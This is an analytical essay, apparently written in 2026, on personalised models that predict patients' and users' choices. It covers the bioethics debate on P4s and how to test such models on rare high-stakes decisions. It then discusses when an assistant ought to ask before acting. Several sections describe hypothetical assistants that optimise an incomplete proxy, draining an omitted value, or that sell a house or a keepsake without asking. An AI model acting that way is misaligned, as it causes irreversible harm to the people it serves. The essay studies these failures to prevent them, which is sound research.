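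Some bioethicists want to build a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. This would be a language model trained further on material from or about one patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records or answers to hypothetical questions. Doctors and relatives could ask it what the patient would have chosen. Its supporters see it as an improvement on predictors that use only demographic data, which critics had faulted for leaving out the patient's own values.

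In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) presents a dilemma for this proposal. Either the patient's records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, or they don't.

If a patient has left evidence of what they would choose, people can read it for themselves. Marchegiani imagines a woman called Alice who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, she had told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But people can learn more from her original remark than from the prediction, including when she said it, to whom, and how seriously.

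If the records contain no such evidence, the P4 will still produce an answer, but it has to rely on patterns from its general training. It then has the same weakness as a demographic predictor, but relatives may think the answer comes from Alice's own values. Marchegiani considers this misleading as well as unhelpful, especially if the model imitates Alice's writing style.

In the most realistic case, the evidence about a person's values is mixed. Suppose Alice spent most of her life in a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its view. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often.

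Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find Alice's statements for and against treatment and show them word for word, with dates and sources, so that relatives and doctors could weigh them. The tool would expose more private information than a P4, which Marchegiani accepts is a serious drawback.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer similar objections from other critics. They regard the risk that a P4 falls back on its general training as a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly the personal data affect the model. They also point out that a P4 could give reasons for its prediction, and people could assess those reasons. In their example, the reason is an email in which the patient described someone who could not communicate after a stroke and said he would never want to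 be kept alive like that. They compare the P4 with current practice, in which surrogates are often wrong and some patients have no surrogate. Six of the 15 participants in the study by Sim and colleagues could not name a trusted person to decide for them.

A P4 that quotes real messages, as in the email example, does part of what the search tool would do, which narrows the disagreement. But a language model can invent a plausible reason, and Marchegiani argues that nobody can currently trace a P4's answer reliably to particular messages in its training data. Someone would therefore have to search the records separately to confirm that the quoted email exists. Even if it does, it might not be what led the model to its prediction.

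Marchegiani's case that a P4 is unnecessary is strong for a patient like Alice, who stated her view directly, but weaker when the evidence is indirect. In the kidney study, a model fitted to 20 of a person's answers could usually predict their choice on a new pair, even if none of the 20 contained the answer. Relatives who read the same 20 answers might not manage this. Marchegiani counts remarks about religion or attitudes to risk as relevant evidence, but someone must work out what they imply about a ventilator. Surrogates don't seem to be good at this, since discussions with the patient did not make them more accurate.

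What counts as "unhelpful" also depends on the aim. The one-rule predictor was as accurate as surrogates even though it contained no personal evidence. Marchegiani's main complaint about such predictions is that, even when correct, they aren't based on the patient's own values. Marchegiani accepts that experiments will have to settle the question of accuracy, but wants researchers to compare a P4 with the search tool as well as with unaided surrogates. That seems the right comparison, because it would show whether the model adds anything for people who already have the evidence.

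The dispute is also about whether to ask people in advance instead. Marchegiani argues that someone willing to answer hypothetical questions for a P4 could use the time to write an advance directive, a document stating their treatment wishes. Funer and Hempeler add that a directive is a decision by the patient as well as evidence of a preference, so it should outrank even a very accurate prediction. Earp and colleagues agree that an up-to-date directive covering the exact situation would be ideal. But they note that decades of campaigns for directives have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made end-of-life care match patients' goals more often.

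### An 85% figure that is easy to misread

In an experiment that both sides discuss, language models received transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and then predicted how those people would answer a social survey. Earp and colleagues put the accuracy at about 85% and say that a P4 with roughly that accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. Marchegiani puts it at 84% and replies that the models had the interview in their prompt. Years of emails would probably not fit there, and training the models further on the emails would probably work less well.

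The figure is also a relative measure. Earp and colleagues explain elsewhere in the same paper that the models reached about 85% of the consistency participants showed when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the models would have matched 68% of the answers, which happens to equal the average for surrogates. The comparison is loose, since the survey covered topics such as politics and religion, but the claim that such a model would be much better than most surrogates needs a direct test on medical choices.

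### Hypothetical choices and unequal mistakes

Nearly all of this evidence consists of hypothetical choices by people well enough to answer questions. Shalowitz and colleagues think surrogates may do worse in real cases, when they are stressed and have to understand complicated medical facts. Patients might also choose differently once they are ill. A predictor trained on hypothetical answers could do well in every test so far and still fail to predict what real patients choose.

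Predictions about real cases are hard to check because the patient may die, and the illness may have changed one who recovers. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could make predictions from earlier data, then compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after they recover. This would be slow, but the answers would come from people who were close to facing the decision.

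Earp and colleagues also say that a P4 should recommend the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even if the person would actually choose differently, for example by refusing an injection only because of a fear of needles. This aim is reasonable, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to use. If a model disagreed with Omar about resuscitation because he had misjudged the odds, its answer would count as an error, even if he would have welcomed the correction.

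An accuracy score also gives every mistake equal weight. In the study by Sim and colleagues, the model recommended resuscitation in 13 of the 43 cases where the participant had refused it, and recommended against it in six of the 32 cases where the participant wanted it. The first kind of mistake might bring weeks of unwanted treatment, while the second could end the life of someone who wanted to go on living. Patients may disagree about which is worse, so even a score weighted by stakes would need to use each patient's own view.

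Finally, the models with published results learned mainly from data about health, treatment or similar dilemmas. None of them used two years of groceries, flights and meetings to predict a choice about life support. A P4 trained on a patient's emails and purchase history would come much closer to Ruth's assistant, but Earp and colleagues are still working on a prototype.

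## Designing a test for rare, high-stakes choices

A test of Ruth's assistant would have to fit the model on one kind of choice and score it on another:

1. Define the high-stakes class before anyone sees a prediction.
2. Fit the model on everyday choices only.
3. Collect high-stakes cases on purpose instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.
4. Ask each person how much worse the wrong option would be, and score mistakes by that stake.
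5. Report results for each class of choice and each person, as well as overall.
6. Compare the model with simpler predictors and with the person's own repeated answers.
7. Examine the largest mistakes one at a time.

### Fixing the definition first

A developer who defines "high-stakes" after seeing the results can usually find a definition that makes the model look good. Suppose there are 20 reasonable definitions, and the model predicts no better under any of them than it does overall. If each definition has an independent 5% chance of making the model look significantly better by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

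The definition of a high-stakes choice should use facts that anyone can check without the model, such as whether the person can undo the choice within a month, whether it involves more than a month's income, and whether it affects their health, home or family. The person's own rating of the stakes can add cases that these criteria miss.

The model's predicted gap between the options is a poor way to identify high-stakes choices. If the model has missed whatever makes a choice important to Ruth, it may predict a small gap, and the test would leave that choice out. People should also make each choice and rate its stakes before they see the prediction, because participants in the study by Sim and colleagues often came to accept the model's answer.

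### How many cases the test needs

If a model's true error rate is p, it gets n independent cases all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence, for a model that made no mistakes:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The last column of the table assumes that one choice in 1,000 is high-stakes.

| High-stakes cases, no mistakes | Upper limit on the error rate | Everyday choices needed to meet that many |
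|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,000,000 |

If Ruth's assistant recorded 20 choices a day, it would need 41 years to record 300,000. A company with 1,000 such users would need 15 days, but most of them would contribute no high-stakes case. The company could estimate an overall error rate, but not how well the model works for any one person.

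The cases also have to be independent. Suppose 30 people each supply ten cases. If the model has missed something important about one person, it may get all ten of that person's cases wrong. In the extreme case, the 300 cases amount to only 30 independent tests, and even after a perfect score the true error rate could be as high as 9.5%. Recruiting more people is therefore better than asking each person more questions, unless the aim is to measure accuracy for individuals.

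The model is unlikely to score perfectly, since the models of medical choices were wrong about 18% to 30% of the time. If its error rate is 20%, a test on 300 cases would estimate that rate with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Showing that the model is more accurate than a simpler predictor would take more cases. If the two make different predictions in a fifth of the cases and the model is five percentage points more accurate, the test needs about 620 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

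### Posing dilemmas instead of waiting for them

The easiest way to get this many cases is to describe high-stakes choices and ask people what they would do. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, a session of 60 comparisons took about 22 minutes and participants earned $12 an hour, so each judgment cost about seven cents. Keeping people in the study was harder. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five.

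Posed dilemmas also let the researcher control how hard each choice is and repeat it. Keswani and colleagues tried 17 candidate pairs of patients on 67 people, then chose six that ranged from near agreement to wide disagreement. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest the features split four against four. Each of the six pairs appeared twice in every session, so the researchers could measure how consistently people answered. Real decisions rarely allow this, because no two people face quite the same choice and few people face it twice.

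The main loss is realism. People sometimes choose differently when the consequences are real, as the experiments with lotteries and electric shocks showed. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice on an investment task, had no capital at risk, and the paper calls for experiments in which decisions carry material costs. Researchers can make moderate stakes real by carrying out one of each participant's choices, but they cannot do this for the sale of a house.

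A posed dilemma also contains only the considerations its designer thought of. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four participants said they needed more information to judge some pairs of patients, and that it might change their answer. This matters because the test is meant to reveal considerations the model lacks. If Ruth reads about selling "a house", her answer won't reflect her attachment to her parents' house. The dilemmas should therefore be about people's own homes, relatives and possessions wherever possible.

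A researcher could check the model against past decisions by finding people who recently sold a family home or turned down a job, fitting the model on their records from before the decision, and seeing whether it predicts what they did. These choices are real, but the sample leaves out people who avoid making them. Even 50 such cases would help show whether accuracy on posed dilemmas greatly overstates accuracy on real decisions.

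### Weighting cases by frequency and stake

A test that deliberately includes many high-stakes cases no longer has the same mix of choices as daily life. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each case the weight

w = share of such cases in use / share of such cases in the test

Suppose a test has 300 everyday cases and 300 high-stakes ones, but only one choice in 1,000 is high-stakes in use. To match that rate, each everyday case gets a weight of 1.998 and each high-stakes case a weight of 0.002. If the model is right on 95% of the everyday cases and half of the high-stakes ones, its unweighted accuracy is 72.5% and its weighted accuracy is just under 95%. The weighted figure correctly describes how often the model would be right in use, but the failure on high-stakes cases barely changes it, so the report should also give the accuracy for each class.

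Weighting in the other direction is much less reliable. Suppose a developer has a log of 10,000 choices, ten of them high-stakes, and wants to estimate accuracy for a mix in which half are high-stakes. Each of the ten then gets a weight of 500, and every other choice gets about 0.5. One extra mistake among the ten raises the estimated error rate by five percentage points. Statisticians summarise this loss of precision with the effective sample size:

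n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

With these weights, the log is roughly as informative as 40 equally weighted cases. If the log contained no high-stakes choices, the formula for the weight would require dividing by zero, and reweighting Ruth's grocery choices could not provide evidence about her decisions on her house.

Scoring by stake has the same effect on precision, because a choice with a stake of 1,000 counts as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 choices, the model's expected loss was about 5,500. An estimate from a random sample of 10,000 choices, ten of them rare, would typically be off by about 1,600, compared with about 300 for an estimate from 300 rare and 300 ordinary cases, weighted by frequency and stake.

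Analysts often cap the largest weights to reduce noise. Here a cap would mainly reduce the influence of the high-stakes cases, so analysts who use one should also report the uncapped result.

### What to compare the model with

A model can predict a person's high-stakes choices accurately without containing any information about that person. Four comparisons help identify the source of its accuracy.

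| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to the same dilemma | Whether the model does more than predict what most people want |
| A pooled model of the same design | Whether personal weights improve the predictions |
| The model fitted to another person | Whether the weights capture something specific to this person |
| The person's own repeated answers | How much of the remaining error any model could remove |

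Eldagla and colleagues show how useful it can be to compare a person's model with someone else's. Among their invented users, each user's own model was 40 percentage points more accurate than one fitted to another user chosen at random. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

The kidney studies lack some of these comparisons. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a network fitted to each person's choices was right 82% of the time, but the paper didn't include a similar network fitted to everyone else's choices. In another of the paper's experiments, which used 14 fixed pairs of patients, the most common answer to each pair matched 83% of people's responses. Many of those pairs were easy, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that predictions can be 82% accurate without using any information about the individual.

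Keswani and colleagues included a pooled model, which made more errors than the personal ones. However, the pooled model was a language model that read descriptions of the patients, while the personal models were small networks built for numerical data. Some of the difference in errors may therefore come from the type of model rather than from the personal data.

### Results for each person and the largest mistakes

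Average results can hide people whose choices the model predicts badly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Adapts to Any* that training for average performance can neglect users with unusual needs. Like a compact value model, their method describes each user by weights on shared reward functions, but its training puts more emphasis on the users who are hardest to predict. A test can address the same problem by reporting accuracy and the share of value lost for the worst-predicted tenth of people.

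Some people will be in the worst-predicted tenth by chance. If the model is truly 80% accurate for everyone and each person answers ten dilemmas, it will get at least half the answers wrong for about 33 people in 1,000. Giving the worst-predicted people a second set of dilemmas would show which of them the model really predicts poorly.

The tester should then rank the model's wrong predictions by how much was at stake and review perhaps the top 20 with the people who made those choices. Each person answers the dilemma again and explains the answer. If the first answer was a slip, the second should be different. A consideration missing from the model should come up in the explanation. If several people mention the same one, the developer can add a factor for it, but must then test the new model on new cases.

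People's explanations of their choices also need careful interpretation. Keswani and colleagues found that the people with the most consistent answers relied on few features but named relatively many as important. They may have been wrong about how they decided, or perhaps the extra features do matter to them but were never decisive in the dilemmas.

### A ranking that hid dangerous failures

The study of medical chatbots by Elhassan and colleagues shows why the breakdown by class matters. In its 26,804 comparisons, the model clinicians ranked first failed on harmlessness (a score of −1 or lower on a scale from −2 to +2) in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for the model in third place.

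Failures varied even more between specialties. The table gives the share of answers that failed on either harmlessness or accuracy.

| Specialty | Answers | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 1,226 | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 38.2% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 3.6% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% |

The 41 general surgery answers contained no failures, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, so these data can't show that the chatbots are safer on surgery than on reproductive health. The figure for heart traces is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives failure rates of 35% to 53% for the five models that read them, and the two tables may count failures differently. By either count, a hospital that looked only at the overall ranking would not have known how often the models failed on heart traces.

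Heart traces can't explain the gap between 18.0% and 5.0%, because clinicians didn't assess either of those two models on them. Other differences in the models' mixes of cases might explain it.

Comparing answers within pairs avoids this problem. In each of about 5,200 comparisons, one clinician chose between two answers and scored both. The preferred answer scored worse on harmlessness than the rejected one in only 4.0% of cases, but it scored no better in 46.0%. The clinicians' preferences therefore often gave no information about harm.

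Some statements in the paper's text and figures don't match its main table, which is more reliable. According to the text, some of the most preferred models have negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but the only negative average in the table is the ninth-place model's score for accuracy. The text also refers to 13 models, while the table lists 12. One figure shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the rate of harmful answers, but the correlation calculated from the table is about −0.06, so preference was almost unrelated to that rate across these 12 models.

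This study tests a ranking of chatbots based on many clinicians' preferences. It doesn't fit a model with a few factors to any one person's choices, so it provides no direct evidence about how often such models fail. But its method would suit a test of them, because it collects judgments of harm separately from preferences and reports failures by type of case.

### Tests of personalised models so far

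As of December 2026, no published test appears to fit a personalised reward model on everyday choices and then score it on high-stakes ones. Existing tests each cover part of the problem.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers about arts, lifestyle and society. In each pair, a language model wrote one answer to meet a user's personal criteria and the other to avoid meeting them. The best accuracy on any of the three topics was 75.9%, from a model that had no information about the user. That model may have picked up on general quality, since human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful. PAL, one of the compact models discussed earlier, performed at chance, but it had little to learn from because the benchmark has only one question per user. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests another personalised reward model on PRISM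 and on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Neither paper tests high-stakes choices separately.

The test closest in subject to AI safety is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). It asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. It deliberately drew 64% of the requests from the middle of the range, where people were likely to disagree. Personalisation significantly improved predictions of individual ratings. This is encouraging, and because everyone rated the same requests, personalised predictions can be compared directly with the most common answer. However, participants were judging strangers' requests and had nothing at stake. Features of the request explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while people's traits explained about 2% on their own and 7% when combined with one another.

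Other benchmarks test whether an answer is safe for a particular user. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* has 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains, and giving models information about the user raised their safety scores by 43.2%. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests for answers that are harmless to most people but dangerous to some. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) adds images and hides the user's profile, to test whether the model recognises that it lacks important information. An assistant needs these abilities, but they differ from predicting a choice. For example, a system could give a person safe advice about a risky operation without being able to predict whether they may knowingly choose to have it.

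The missing test looks feasible. Kirk and colleagues persuaded 530 PRISM participants to return after two years. Posing ten high-stakes dilemmas to each of them would have produced 5,300 choices from people whose everyday ratings were already on file. But PRISM has so few ratings per person that a failure to predict those choices would be hard to interpret. Community Alignment participants who made 200 or more comparisons would be better candidates, if the researchers could contact them again.

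## Deciding when the assistant should act and when it should ask

An assistant may not need to predict high-stakes choices if it can recognise them and ask the person. This is the strongest reply to the worries about compact value models, because the model can still handle everyday choices, such as groceries, while the person makes the high-stakes ones, such as buying a house.

Questions take up the person's time, so the assistant should ask only when

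p × s > c

where p is the probability that it would choose wrongly, s is the stake and c is the cost of asking. Suppose p is 5% and c is 1. At a stake of 1, the expected loss from acting is 0.05, so the assistant should act. At a stake of 1,000 it is 50, so the assistant should ask. The two costs are equal at a stake of 20.

In the earlier example of 10,000 choices, the model correctly predicted 95% of the ordinary ones and half of the ten rare ones, for a total loss of 5,499.5. Asking about the ten rare choices adds a loss of 10 but prevents a loss of 5,000. Most of the remaining loss comes from mistakes on ordinary choices. Asking about those isn't worthwhile, because each question would add a loss of 1 and prevent an average loss of 0.05.

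The rule works here even though it uses an error estimate of 5% for the rare choices, where the model's actual error rate is 50%. At a stake of 1,000, the assistant asks whenever the estimate is above 0.1%. But a compact model can easily produce a lower estimate. If it scores selling seven points above keeping, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an error probability of 0.09%, and the assistant would sell without asking.

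OpenAI gives its models similar guidance. Under the version quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the drawbacks of asking. The guidance gives financial transactions as an example of actions that are hard to reverse. According to *Act or Clarify?* (2026), rational choice theory similarly predicts that uncertainty will have the greatest effect on whether people ask when mistakes have serious consequences.

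In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller version of the rule. Their assistant, REVOIR, lists what the user might want and simulates how the user would answer a question in each case. It asks only if the expected improvement in its action outweighs the downside of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

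In a separate question-answering task, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answer afterwards, since a correction supplies the same information. Asking less makes sense for an answer or a recipe, but not for the sale of a house, which the user can't correct afterwards. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results don't show how well the method works with real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort, so developers can't assume that a more capable assistant will ask when it should.

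### Grave choices that look ordinary

The rule depends on the assistant's estimate of the stakes. If that estimate comes from a model that leaves out the value that matters, the assistant will mistake a grave choice for an ordinary one. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to sell whatever is in a kitchen cupboard, and it lists an old cookbook for $3. The margins are full of her mother's handwriting. The model includes only price, condition and how often Ruth uses a thing, so it puts the stakes at a dollar or two and the assistant doesn't ask. The same gap in the model causes both the wrong prediction and the failure to ask.

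To avoid this, the assistant only has to know what could matter to Ruth, which is often easier than knowing which option she would choose. People disagree about whether to sell a parent's house, but most would agree that it is a serious decision. General knowledge about people is therefore enough to identify the decision as high-stakes, even if the assistant knows nothing about Ruth's attachment to the house. Such knowledge helps less with the cookbook, which looks like any other until someone opens it.

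The table shows what happens in the 10,000-choice example if the assistant recognises only some of the rare choices. The totals include the cost of asking.

| Rare choices recognised | Questions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,499.5 |
| All ten | 10 | 509.5 |
| Five, with the model right on half of the other five | 5 | 3,004.5 |
| Five, with the model wrong on all of the other five | 5 | 5,504.5 |

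If the assistant recognises half of the cases, asking removes only about half of the avoidable loss, and that assumes the model predicts equally well in the recognised and missed cases. In the last row, the model would have been right about the five choices the assistant asks about and is wrong about the five it doesn't. The questions then prevent no mistakes, and the total is slightly higher than if the assistant had never asked. Real cases probably fall between the last two rows, because a value missing from the model tends to make both the prediction and the estimated stake wrong.

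### Uncertainty about weights on known factors

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* presents Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), a method that records how uncertain a person's weights are. VRF represents each user as a bell curve in a space of preferences, with a centre and a spread. It makes a separate estimate from each comparison the user makes, then combines the estimates so that more precise ones count for more. Each shared factor is also a bell curve in this space, and the user's weight on a factor is larger when the two curves are closer together.

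To predict a choice, VRF checks how far the factors disagree. If factor k favours the first option by d(k) points and the user's weight on it is w(k), the method calculates a mean and a variance:

m = Σ w(k) · d(k)

v = Σ w(k) · (d(k) − m)²

The probability that the user prefers the first option is then approximately the logistic function of

m / √(1 + πv/8)

Suppose Ruth has equal weights on two factors, and the model compares selling something with keeping it.

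| Lead for selling on each factor | Mean | Variance | Probability of selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| 8 and −2 | 3 | 25 | 71% |

An ordinary compact model would give 95% in both cases. With a stake of 10 and an asking cost of 1, an assistant using VRF would act in the first case and ask in the second.

This improves the probabilities on familiar kinds of choice. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, down from 8.4 for a pooled model, while accuracy rose from 60.1% to 61.8%. The gap also narrowed in most other tests, though it widened slightly on the larger of two sets of Reddit summaries.

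But this uncertainty covers only the factors already in the model. If Ruth's attachment to her parents' house isn't among them, it adds nothing to the mean or the variance. When both known factors favour selling by three points, the variance is zero and the probability is 95%, whether or not she is attached to the house. More data of the same kind won't help. After 100 equally informative comparisons, the spread around Ruth's position is a tenth of what it was after one, even if all 100 were about groceries.

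### Looking for factors that are missing or untested

An assistant can sometimes detect that its model is missing a factor because the person does things the model can't explain. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that inferred a person's preferences from orders and could overrule an order that looked like a mistake. Robots whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the true model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. This is a reason not to make a value model as compact as its everyday fit allows, at least if the assistant uses it to decide when to defer.

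Milli and colleagues also devised a check for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a while and counts how often it would have followed an order using a model fitted to that order alone, as if it were the first. If the share is well below 100%, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

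*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) takes a similar approach, in which a robot learns less from a correction that its features can't explain. Ideally the robot would also work out what is missing, but one correction is usually too little evidence for that. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a model that lacks something important may still explain the data fairly well, so the gap looks like slight noise. All three methods need behaviour that depends on the missing feature, and nothing in two years of grocery shopping depends on Ruth's attachment to the house.

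A factor may also be in the model but poorly tested. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and passes a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations alone can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, says which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations.

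In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot asks people to choose between two movements instead. It keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, treats the weights on poorly taught ones as unknown, and sets the weights on irrelevant ones close to zero. After five questions, this approach recovered 13% more reward than the standard method, averaged over the simulations.

Treating an untested weight as unknown, instead of setting it to zero, would solve part of Ruth's problem. Suppose the model's other factors put selling the house three points ahead, and its estimate of her weight on selling her parents' things has a standard deviation of five points. There is then a 27% chance that Ruth would prefer to keep the house, so the assistant would ask her.

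This works only if the factor is on the candidate list. In both robot studies, the researchers supplied the list, and a language model helped judge which features were relevant. A language model would probably list attachment to a family home, but nothing would lead it to list attachment to one particular cookbook.

### Optimising an incomplete model

So far the assistant has only responded to choices that came up. If it instead looks for ways to make Ruth's life better according to the model, a missing value can do more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved an early theoretical result about this. They make three main assumptions:

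- The person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
- The AI system pursues a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the attributes, as far as it can.

If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could reduce one further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

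Suppose an assistant plans Ruth's 12 free hours a week. She values paid work, exercise and time with her sister, and the value she gets from each is the square root of the hours she spends on it. The assistant's model of her values omits time with her sister.

| | Work | Exercise | Sister | Model's score | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Midway | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
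| End | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The incomplete model helps Ruth at first, so a short trial would make it look good. But the assistant keeps taking hours from her sister, and Ruth ends up worse off than she started.

Her loss here is limited because hours can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to meet the second condition.

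They consider two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Ruth's assistant would keep the ten hours with her sister as they are and rearrange only the other two. This is hard to do when nobody has listed the attributes that need protecting.

The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. At each check, the person chooses the attributes for which a little more of the shared resource would now do the most good. Ruth would start with work and exercise, then add time with her sister once the first two had four hours each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this keeps improving the outcome until more of the resource would do equal good for every attribute. But the system must not waste resources, must change the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and must let the person revise its objective.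 A weekly schedule can meet these conditions, but a house sale can't, because it happens in one step, before Ruth can revise anything.

Later work shows that a proxy can go badly wrong even when it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy is correct except that it also rewards reaching an intermediate step, at a twentieth of the reward for the goal. After reaching the goal, the system spends a very long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more proxy reward by staying at the intermediate step forever. An assistant that valued Ruth's savings for their own sake might likewise never let her spend them.

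These results concern optimising, which is more dangerous than predicting a choice someone else has posed. If a buyer makes an offer and the assistant mispredicts Ruth's answer, the missing value causes one mistake. But if she tells the assistant to raise as much cash as it can, it may think of selling the house, and then her mother's ring. The assistant would then be creating grave choices itself, so they would no longer be one in a thousand.

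### When a question doesn't help

An assistant can recognise a grave choice and still be unable to ask the person about it. An unconscious patient can't answer, and surrogates are often wrong about what the patient would want. Ruth can't answer before the offer expires.

In her case, the assistant can still compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose this offer is ten points better for her than waiting for another buyer, if she would prefer to sell. She would then lose ten points if the assistant let it lapse. If she would prefer to keep the house, she would lose 1,000 points if the assistant sold it. Even if the model correctly gives a 95% probability that she would sell, the expected gain from signing is 9.5 points and the expected loss is 50. The assistant would have to be more than 99% sure before signing made sense.

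A person in a hurry may also give the wrong answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a case in which the human's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. Asking carries a penalty of 3, and a wrong action carries an extra penalty of 10. A robot whose own diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, it should act, because the expected penalty is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If the penalty for asking were 10, it should never ask.

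*CAPTURE* (2026), which studies personalised assistants, also counts the chance of a wrong answer as part of the cost of asking. If the assistant simply follows the answer, and the answer is wrong with probability w, the rule becomes

(p − w) × s > c

When p and w are both 5%, no question is worth asking, however large the stake. If p is really 50%, as it was for the rare choices in the example, even a hurried answer is valuable. An assistant that underestimates its own error would therefore fail to ask questions it needs to ask.

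Asking too many questions can also cause delays. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can ask, search old records for the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time, so each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each task separately is always optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced average loss by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

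This means that the burden a question places on Ruth depends on what else is waiting. A question about the house could wait behind one about a hotel booking if the assistant has underestimated the stakes. Searching first can help, since an old email to her sister might make the question unnecessary.

The wording of a question can change the answer too, especially if the person is still forming a preference. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot could name the feature it was unsure about and ask people to focus on it. In a study with 12 participants, this made their answers more informative and easier to give, though one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

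If the assistant asks Ruth whether it matters that the house was her parents', she will probably say yes. That doesn't tell the assistant whether it matters more than the money, and the question may have made her think more about her parents. If the assistant instead described the whole choice, with the reasons on both sides, she would have more to read, but her answer would be more useful.

### Caution, standing instructions and editing the model

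The assistant can make up for some of what the model misses by asking before it does anything it can't undo, which requires no knowledge of Ruth's values. Suppose it recognises five of the ten rare choices from its model, and this rule catches four of the others but also prompts 100 questions about ordinary choices. The total loss falls from 3,004.5 to 1,103.5, because each missed rare choice adds 500 on average, while an unnecessary question adds about 1. At 20 choices a day, Ruth would get about one question every five days, which seems bearable.

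Being cautious about irreversible actions doesn't settle every case, though. Selling the blender is as irreversible as selling the cookbook, but an assistant that asked about every item in the cupboard would be little use. Taking an hour a week from Ruth's sister looks reversible each time, but the accumulated loss may not be. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. For a patient who needs a ventilator tonight, the cautious choice is usually to start treatment that doctors can later stop, although the patient might have refused it.

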